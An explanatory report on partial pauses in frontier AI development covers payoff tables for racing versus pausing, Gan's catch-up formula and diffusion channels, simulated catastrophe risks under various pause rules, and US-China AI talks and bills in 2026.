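# Verification and Defection Under Partial Pauses on AI Development

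## What is a partial pause, and which restrictions exist now?

A partial pause is a halt or slowdown of frontier AI development that binds some states or firms but leaves others free to continue. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given date and the work that produces their successors. In a well-known 2023 appeal, over a thousand scientists and people from the industry, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, asked AI labs to pause for at least six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

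A common objection to such proposals is that a government that holds back its own companies may let a foreign programme take the lead. The usual reply is that rivals should stop together and check on each other. Whether this answers the objection depends on what stops, who agrees to stop, and what each side gains by carrying on.

### What stops, and who is left out

AI developers need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides a lab's compute among three uses that share the same chips: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In Gan's version of a pause, capability research stops while safety research continues and the stock of chips keeps growing. In a slowdown, a lab reduces but does not eliminate the share of compute that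 goes to capability research.

A pause can be partial because some states stay out of it. Gan uses Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as a leading example. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 once AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. These measures are about as thorough as any proposed, but if only these two states signed the deal, any third state with enough chips could continue developing AI.

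Firms can stay out of a pause too. When one company slows down voluntarily, its competitors don't have to follow. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were voluntarily slowing down in September 2026.

The easiest gap to overlook is in the activities a pause covers. Even if every state and firm signed a pause, progress could continue through whatever the text leaves out. Research on algorithms is the standard worry, because a better algorithm gets more capability out of the same chips. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Senate, has the stated purpose of stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws that protect the public from AI's dangers. A halt to construction does not restrict research in existing data centres. Gan's pause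 has the opposite gap, since it stops the research but lets hardware accumulate.

People who worry that "someone will keep going" often confuse outsiders with defectors. An outsider is a state or firm that never accepted the restriction, so it breaks no promise and may have little reason to hide what it is doing. Defection means accepting a restriction and then breaking it, openly or in secret. The other participants can try to persuade, pay or threaten an outsider, or deny it chips, from the first day, but they can't respond to a secret defector until they discover the defection. The most dangerous kind of defection is a breakout, in which the defector gains a decisive advantage before the others can respond.

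### The game between two countries

Game theory gives a compact description of the temptation. Suppose two countries each choose between pausing and advancing, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. Each of the four possible outcomes has a payoff for each country, which is a single number for how good the outcome is for that country overall.

Gan builds the payoffs from a few ingredients. Surviving is worth 1 to a country. Strategic control, meaning the power that comes with leading in AI, is worth another 4 to a country that has all of it and 2 to a country that has half. A catastrophe wipes out both. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if nobody advances, 20 percent if one country does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs then follow by arithmetic:

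| Outcome for a country | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances alone | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both advance | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It pauses alone | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Nobody should read these as measurements. Gan states that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and calls the other national values illustrative as well. The basic argument needs only their order. Laid out as a game, with country A's payoff first in each cell and country B's second, they look like this:

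| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B pauses, A gets 2.5 by pausing and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. Advancing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it is A's best choice whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so advancing is its dominant strategy too.

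So both countries advance and each gets 1.0, although each would have gotten 2.5 if both had paused. This outcome is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning the only outcome in which neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when each player's dominant strategy leads to a result that both like less than another available one. Any four payoffs produce this dilemma if advancing alone is best, followed by both pausing, then both advancing, then pausing alone.

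On these numbers, A does better by advancing whether B pauses or advances, but for different reasons. If B pauses, A's motive is greed. Advancing gives A the other half of strategic control, worth 1.6 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. The added danger takes 0.3 off the value of the control A already had, and extra costs take another 0.6, so A comes out 0.7 ahead. If B is already advancing, A's motive is fear of finishing second. Joining the race doubles the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent, but A still gains because it recovers control worth 1.2 and loses 0.8 to extra cost and danger.

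Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both show restraint and 1.0 if they race. Of the 1.5 difference, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Each country could give up as much as 1.5 to make an agreement hold and still do no worse than in the race.

A pausing country gets the same payoff, 0.6, whether its rival is an outsider or a secret defector. It can see an outsider advancing and resume racing for a payoff of 1.0, but with a secret defector it believes its payoff is 2.5 and has no reason to change course. Monitoring, which means collecting information on whether others are keeping to a restriction, helps with this problem. Verification is monitoring plus a judgement, by agreed or national means, of whether a party complies.

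The table is a drastic simplification. It has two players, a single round of choices and identical payoffs on both sides, although Gan's model has a leader, which is ahead in capability, and a follower. The table is still a useful reference point because each simplification can be dropped separately.

### Changing one number

If the payoff for advancing alone drops from 3.2 to 2.0 and nothing else changes, sole control is worth 2.5 to the winner instead of 4, while half of it is still worth 2. Perhaps a lone winner can do less with its lead than it had hoped.

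| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 2.0 |
| **A advances** | 2.0, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B pauses, A now prefers to pause too, because its payoff is 2.5 rather than 2.0. If B advances, A still prefers to advance. A's only remaining reason to advance is therefore fear that B will, rather than greed. There is no longer a dominant strategy, and the game has two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both advance. This is called an assurance game, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but who will each leave to chase a hare if they doubt the others.

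In an assurance game, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above four in nine, or about 44 percent. In the original game, a country would do better to advance even if it were certain that its rival would pause.

An agreement has to do more in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game. In an assurance game, each side willingly stops once monitoring assures it that the other has really stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, that assurance only makes it safer to cheat, so the agreement must also make each side expect to lose more than it gains by cheating. Whether governments are really in a prisoner's dilemma is disputed.

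Some company leaders talk as if they were in an assurance game. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down, provided that other countries did the same. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cites both remarks in support of his data-centre bill. The remarks are weak evidence that the companies face the payoffs of an assurance game, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also wants the rival to pause and so has reason to make the same offer.

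### Where governments stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty or national law appears to require any state or company to pause frontier AI development. So far there is only a bill in the US Congress and a set of talks between the United States and China.

The talks go back to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when he and President Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed on its form at a summit in Washington in September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, whereas most writers on AI use the word for systems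 well beyond human ability. According to the White House, both sides had agreed to adopt the term, but the Chinese government's announcement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes next to the American one, uses the terms "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

The incident channel can be compared to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel is also no substitute for monitoring, because it carries only what a government chooses to report, and a government cheating on a pause would not report its own cheating.

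On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to be an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), one report of his speech, points out that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The most concrete result was an agreement, announced by Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. On 28 November, Udinmwen's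 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had yet explained how this would work. Even if fully implemented, the agreement would restrict the use of AI in war but not its development.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Such export controls restrict AI development, but they are not a pause, because one side imposes them on the other to stay ahead. On his return, Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished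 business.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, would go much further. According to the sponsors' summary, it would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

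American law alone would not stop a Chinese lab, so the act would create a partial pause. If China kept going, the United States would get a payoff of 0.6 on Gan's numbers. To address this, the sponsors would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

The bill also shows how hard it is to define what a pause covers. What counts as "frontier" changes as the technology advances, but a criminal law needs a fixed threshold. The sponsors set it at systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI now in use has the traits that the bill would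 ban.

The act has not become law. When it appeared, Cappelletti wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

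## How fast does a rival catch up with a developer that stops?

In Gan's payoff table, a country that pauses alone gets 0.6, as if it lost its lead the moment it stopped. But a rival needs time to catch up, and the leader could spend that time on safety research and restart before it loses its place. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan offers an explanation for why catching up would take longer than the lead itself.

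### The catch-up formula

In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means absorbing what the leader has already discovered. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it contributes less as the follower catches up and has less left to copy. A leader that keeps advancing produces new discoveries to copy, but once it stops, the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

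In the simplest version, own research moves the follower forward at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G each month. After the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's total speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

To solve this, add the constant a/δ to the gap. The sum, G + a/δ, decays at exactly the rate δ. It starts at G₀ + a/δ, where G₀ is the gap at the halt, and it equals a/δ when the follower draws level. So it has to shrink by a factor of 1 + δG₀/a. Write u for δG₀/a, which is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time is then

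T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

The lead in months is a different quantity. It measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both were moving at speed a + δG₀, so the lead was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives

T* / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

Without diffusion this ratio is 1, and it rises with u. A six-month lead takes twelve months to close if the ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the halt and closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month. At its initial speed, the follower would close the whole gap in six months, but it slows down as the gap shrinks. After six months it has closed only about 69 percent, and the rest takes another six.

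Gan's 80 percent is the share of the follower's progress that diffusion would have to supply for the lead and the twelve-month catch-up time to be consistent. Both of those figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan did not measure diffusion. If the lead were four months, catching up in a year would require diffusion to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress. If it were eight months, the required share would be 58 percent.

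The less followers copy, the sooner they catch up with a developer that pauses. In the baseline of Gan's fuller simulation, where compute grows and AI speeds up research, the diffusion share is 81 percent and catching up takes 12 months. With the same six-month lag but a diffusion share of 41 percent, it takes 7.6 months, and with no diffusion it takes 6. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had when making the same progress.

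### Slowing down without stopping

Suppose the leader keeps moving at a steady speed v. The gap now changes by v − a − δG each month and drifts towards (v − a)/δ, the level at which it stops changing. If v is at least a, the follower never overtakes. If v is smaller, the follower eventually does, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first.

The threshold for keeping the lead is the follower's own research speed, not its total speed, because the follower gains nothing from diffusion once the two are level. In the six-month example, own research accounts for a fifth of the follower's initial speed, so a leader could slow down by almost 80 percent without ever losing its lead. But any slowdown narrows the gap, and a leader close to the threshold would eventually have almost no time to react if its rival sped up.

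In the fuller simulation, the leader normally spends half its compute on capability research and can cut this share to about 0.86 percent before it risks being overtaken. At 0.5 percent, the follower passes it after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's normal pace. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace, so the leader could match the follower's research with 1.7 percent of the compute it normally spends on its own.

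Real followers probably have more compute than that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes labs behind the frontier, many of them Chinese, as having around a tenth of the compute of the leading ones. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Under Gan's rule, a tenth of the compute gives about 32 percent of the leader's research pace. Gan's cases at 27 and 42 percent had catch-up times of 9.1 and 7.6 months. A follower with a tenth of the compute would therefore need eight or nine months rather than twelve, and the leader's minimum research share would rise from 0.86 to about 5 percent. This is only a rough check, because a few companies' budgets are weak evidence of how much compute a government could assemble by pooling its country's chips.

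### How discoveries reach a follower

Gan's δ combines every way a follower can benefit from the leader's work. Some of these would remain available during a pause.

Publication is the most ordinary way for a developer's knowledge to reach its rivals. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, although OpenAI had published little about how it worked. Part of what rivals learn from a release is that something can be done at all. Copying it still takes experiments and a new training run, and leaders read their followers' papers too.

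People who change jobs carry unpublished know-how with them. This know-how, too, moves in both directions, and the leader may gain more than the rival. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it and build on it. Those copies remain available during a later pause, which matters most for outsiders. If the United States and China both paused, a third country could start from the best open-weight model rather than from nothing.

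Distillation is the most disputed channel. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that it usually means collecting a stronger model's outputs through its paid interface and training another model to predict them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has made a similar accusation against Moonshot. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not ten-fold.

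*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that people overstate the value of distillation. Distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. The larger gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek trained one reasoning model with no examples from other models, which showed that a lab can skip the starting point, though less efficiently. The essay concludes that cutting Chinese labs off from American models would not slow them much. Epoch AI agrees that followers have to do the reinforcement learning themselves, so it and the essay disagree about how much the starting point helps. If the essay is right, and other channels don't make up the difference, Gan's 81 percent is too high and a one-sided pause gains less than a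 year.

Some kinds of pause would still allow distillation. In the simplest version that the AI Futures Project proposes, companies use all their compute to serve customers. Rivals could then keep collecting outputs from the frozen model, although they would gain less and less as they approached its level.

Gan's equation describes theft least well, because it assumes that knowledge leaks out steadily, while someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from secure against foreign states, so a leader that races ahead may be building models for its rival to steal. The group gives this as one reason to slow down even if China does not. If companies used the time to improve their security, the United States could end up with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most. In Gan's simulation, halving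 the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

### How far behind are the followers?

Estimates of the actual gap range from about three months to nine or ten, depending on the measure. One of the newest, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), counts the days that open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the American model Amazon Ergo was 177.

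The gap looks wider on some skills and some tests. In May 2026 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index of capabilities. In October its *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

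Comparisons by country give similar numbers. In Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of 7. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

An estimate of the gap on any single date can mislead, because the gap jumps whenever somebody releases a model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October its successor, K3.1 Pro, outscored every American flagship but one on a widely used index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, Raschka put the same model three months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could grow to nine months as export controls and a crackdown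 on distillation take effect. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent in performance, but a percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. A leader that keeps its best models to itself is further ahead than they suggest. With that caveat, the formula turns a lead into a catch-up time:

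| Lead when the leader halts | No diffusion | Diffusion supplies half of progress | Diffusion supplies 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.2 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12.1 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 11.1 months | 16.1 months |

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Bauschard (2026) quotes this claim in *The Race to What?* and criticises it for leaving "lead" undefined. The rule matches the table's column without diffusion, so it is too strict if followers copy a lot. But Amodei (2026) also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. With a six-month lead, the United States could gain a year by pausing alone only if copying supplied about 80 percent of China's progress. With a three-month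 lead, that much copying would give it only six months, and no entry in the table comes close to two years.

### What a one-sided pause does to the risk

Gan also simulates how the leader's choices change the chance of a global catastrophe. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. If there were no other developers, moving at that speed would carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan describes the set-up as illustrative, so the results are useful for seeing which assumptions matter, not as forecasts.

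The chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27 percent if both pause for 12 months.

The last two figures are close because, in this model, most of the first year's benefit comes from what the leader learns about safety, and it learns that whether or not its rival has stopped. If the leader pauses but gives all its compute to customers, the risk falls only to 71 percent. A leader pausing alone has to restart at month 12, when the follower catches up, but a mutual pause can last longer, and one of 24 months brings the risk down to 7 percent.

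Some domestic rules raise global risk when the leader has a rival. Under a risk ceiling, the leader slows down just enough to keep its monthly risk below a limit. Under a model lag, its researchers may use only AI models that are at least a set number of months old. Without a rival, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag would lower it to 68 percent. With a rival racing behind, the ceiling raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the lag raises it to 87 percent.

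The problem with these rules is that they slow the leader late in development, when its models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower, which no rule slows, then has time to catch up, and the world has two very dangerous programmes instead of one. The follower's share of the global risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 with the ceiling and 36 with the lag. A rule that spreads the delay out does much better. Limiting capability research to 5 percent of the leader's compute throughout, with 25 percent for safety, lowers the global risk to 41 percent.

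The AI Futures Project, which proposed versions of all these rules, prefers limits on risk because they slow development late, when caution matters most. But it concedes that more time at lower capability levels might be better if companies can't prevent theft and distillation. Gan's result is another reason to worry about slowing down late, because his follower does harm by running its own unsafe programme, regardless of what it copies.

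All of these figures also assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other's programme. Gan also reports what happens without this assumption, when the follower's programme runs to completion:

| What the leader does while the follower races | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if the follower runs to completion |
|---|---|---|
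| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits capability research to 5%, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps to a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Lets researchers use only older models | 87% | 97% |

The one-sided pause now achieves little, because the follower still goes through its own dangerous period with weak safety research. Even the 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 79 percent, up from 7 percent. The ranking also changes, with the risk ceiling no longer worse than racing and the model lag slightly better.

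In this version, making the follower safer reduces the risk most. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it learned equally fast, the 12-month one-sided pause would leave a risk of 62 percent rather than 94 percent. If it still learned at half the leader's speed but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent. A leader that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to publish what it learns about safety, even if its rival refuses to stop.

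## Is racing always each side's best choice?

In Gan's payoff table, advancing beats pausing whatever the rival does, which makes pausing what game theorists call a dominated strategy. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on a web forum, argues that pausing is dominated in reality too, however dangerous superintelligence may be.

The essay assumes that a government can't know how likely its rival is to cheat in secret, or how likely the cheating is to succeed. The essay therefore compares the largest regret that each choice could bring. A government that pauses might find that its rival has won permanent control of the world. A government that cheats might face sanctions or military strikes if its rival finds out, which would be bad but limited. The essay concludes from this comparison that a rational government would cheat.

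This argument leaves out the danger that made people want a pause. If a government that races may lose control of its own AI, racing could bring at least as much regret as pausing. The author concedes to a reader that this would make the prize a gamble, but replies that cheating would be just as hard to detect. Comparing worst cases also can't show that an option is dominated, because a dominated option has to be worse in every case.

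*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formula. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work.) Each country's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. The formula leaves out catastrophe and counts safety only as something that slows a country down, so pausing lowers a country's payoff by definition. Even then, this is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1, because otherwise both countries gain when both race.

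### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes the risk of disaster in its model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

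A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets an amount that depends on the enmity between them. At enmity 0 a rival's success is as good as its own, and at enmity 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and μ equal to 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. If one team then cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so it gains 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which reduces that gain by 0.005. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team as long as s is above 0.5. Both teams end up at 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Neither team is any more likely to win than if both had been perfectly safe.

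The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams raise the risk in every column. Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.3 over the second team means a safety level of 0.3, and a very close race means almost no safety. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble on low safety, and sometimes one of them wins.

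Extra teams can occasionally lower the risk. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak team wins by taking risks. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study races between states. According to Gan, they work out how states' knowledge of each other's capabilities affects how much safety they choose, and how the risk depends on that knowledge and on how decisive the race is. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon cite the paper as one of several studies of how to promote cooperation in a race, in this case by changing what the rivals know.

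These results suggest that inspectors could make two rivals less careful by revealing that they are level. But the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't make agreements, and the paper notes that secrecy gets in the way of the trust an agreement needs, so inspections might still help where agreements are possible. The teams also can't stop, because somebody always builds the AI in the model. The model therefore explains why racers neglect safety, but it doesn't show whether they would rather not race. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival.

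### When stopping is the better choice

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that last assumption. Their model has two states, a leader and a follower, and each either races towards superintelligence or pauses. The best choice depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leader's lead. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W.
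- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states, whoever caused the catastrophe. It can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than defeat.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is meant to capture doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas somebody always does, so σ works more like luck. The higher it is, the less the lead decides who wins.

Racing gives a state a boost of 0.15 on the same scale as the capability gap, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, and has no chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, so "pausing" here means continuing to develop with full precautions.

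If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Write q for the chance that a state's rival wins in that case, and r for the 15 percent risk. A state prefers to pause next to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

and it prefers to pause even next to a rival that races if

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Both thresholds rise with W and q, so a state must fear a catastrophe more before it will pause if it has more to lose from defeat or is more likely to be defeated. The follower is harder to persuade to pause because its q is larger.

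The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". For W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas put the boundaries at these values of C:

| Lead (Δ) | Both race ("Preemption") | Both pause or both race ("Trust") | Leader pauses, follower races ("Subversion") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
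| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

When W is 1, victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −C. Two evenly matched states are then certain to race only if C is less than 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, and if it is above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did.

Subversion is the world that describes a partial pause. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and C is 2. If both sides race, the leader wins 88 percent of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If only the leader pauses, it still wins 62 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls below 6 percent because only a win by the follower can lead to catastrophe. The leader prefers this outcome, while the follower prefers to keep racing because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Neither side wants to change its choice, so the partial pause is stable.

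The leader needs a big enough lead for this. Roussel and colleagues write that racing dominates near parity, and cite Emery-Xu and co-authors among others in support. Their own formulas differ slightly from this, because the range of C in which both states are certain to race is widest when the lead is about 0.13, just under the boost from racing. At that point the follower can roughly draw level with a cautious leader by racing, so the leader can't risk being cautious.

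The two sides can also race for different reasons. With a lead of 0.1 and C at 2, the leader would pause if the follower did, but the follower would race even if the leader paused. In the terms used earlier, the leader races out of fear and the follower out of greed. Promises from the leader can't stop the follower, which would pause only if its own payoffs changed.

Lower stakes (W) and more luck (σ) both make pausing easier. For two evenly matched states, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that can't be sure of winning has less reason to take risks to win.

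### Why the models disagree

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND model two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, with one of them certain to build AGI first. Accelerating alone improves a country's chance of being first, but if either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss from the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from accelerating alone exceeds this loss, and an assurance game if it doesn't.

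Suppose, for example, that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that a country at normal pace beats an accelerating one 30 percent of the time. If only one country accelerates, its chance of coming first rises from 50 to 70 percent. This increase is worth 1.6, which is 20 percent of the difference of 8 between the prizes.

If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate. If it is 2, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it.

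In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, however great the danger, because the first country to accelerate creates all of the danger and the second adds none. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so one country's restraint helps even when the other races. Whether a one-sided pause can ever make sense depends on which assumption is right.

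Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the racers' premises that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They reason that an AI able to defeat a superpower's army would be just as deadly to its makers if they lost control of it. Rivals might also go to war to stop the project, and whoever controlled the AI could overthrow democracy at home.

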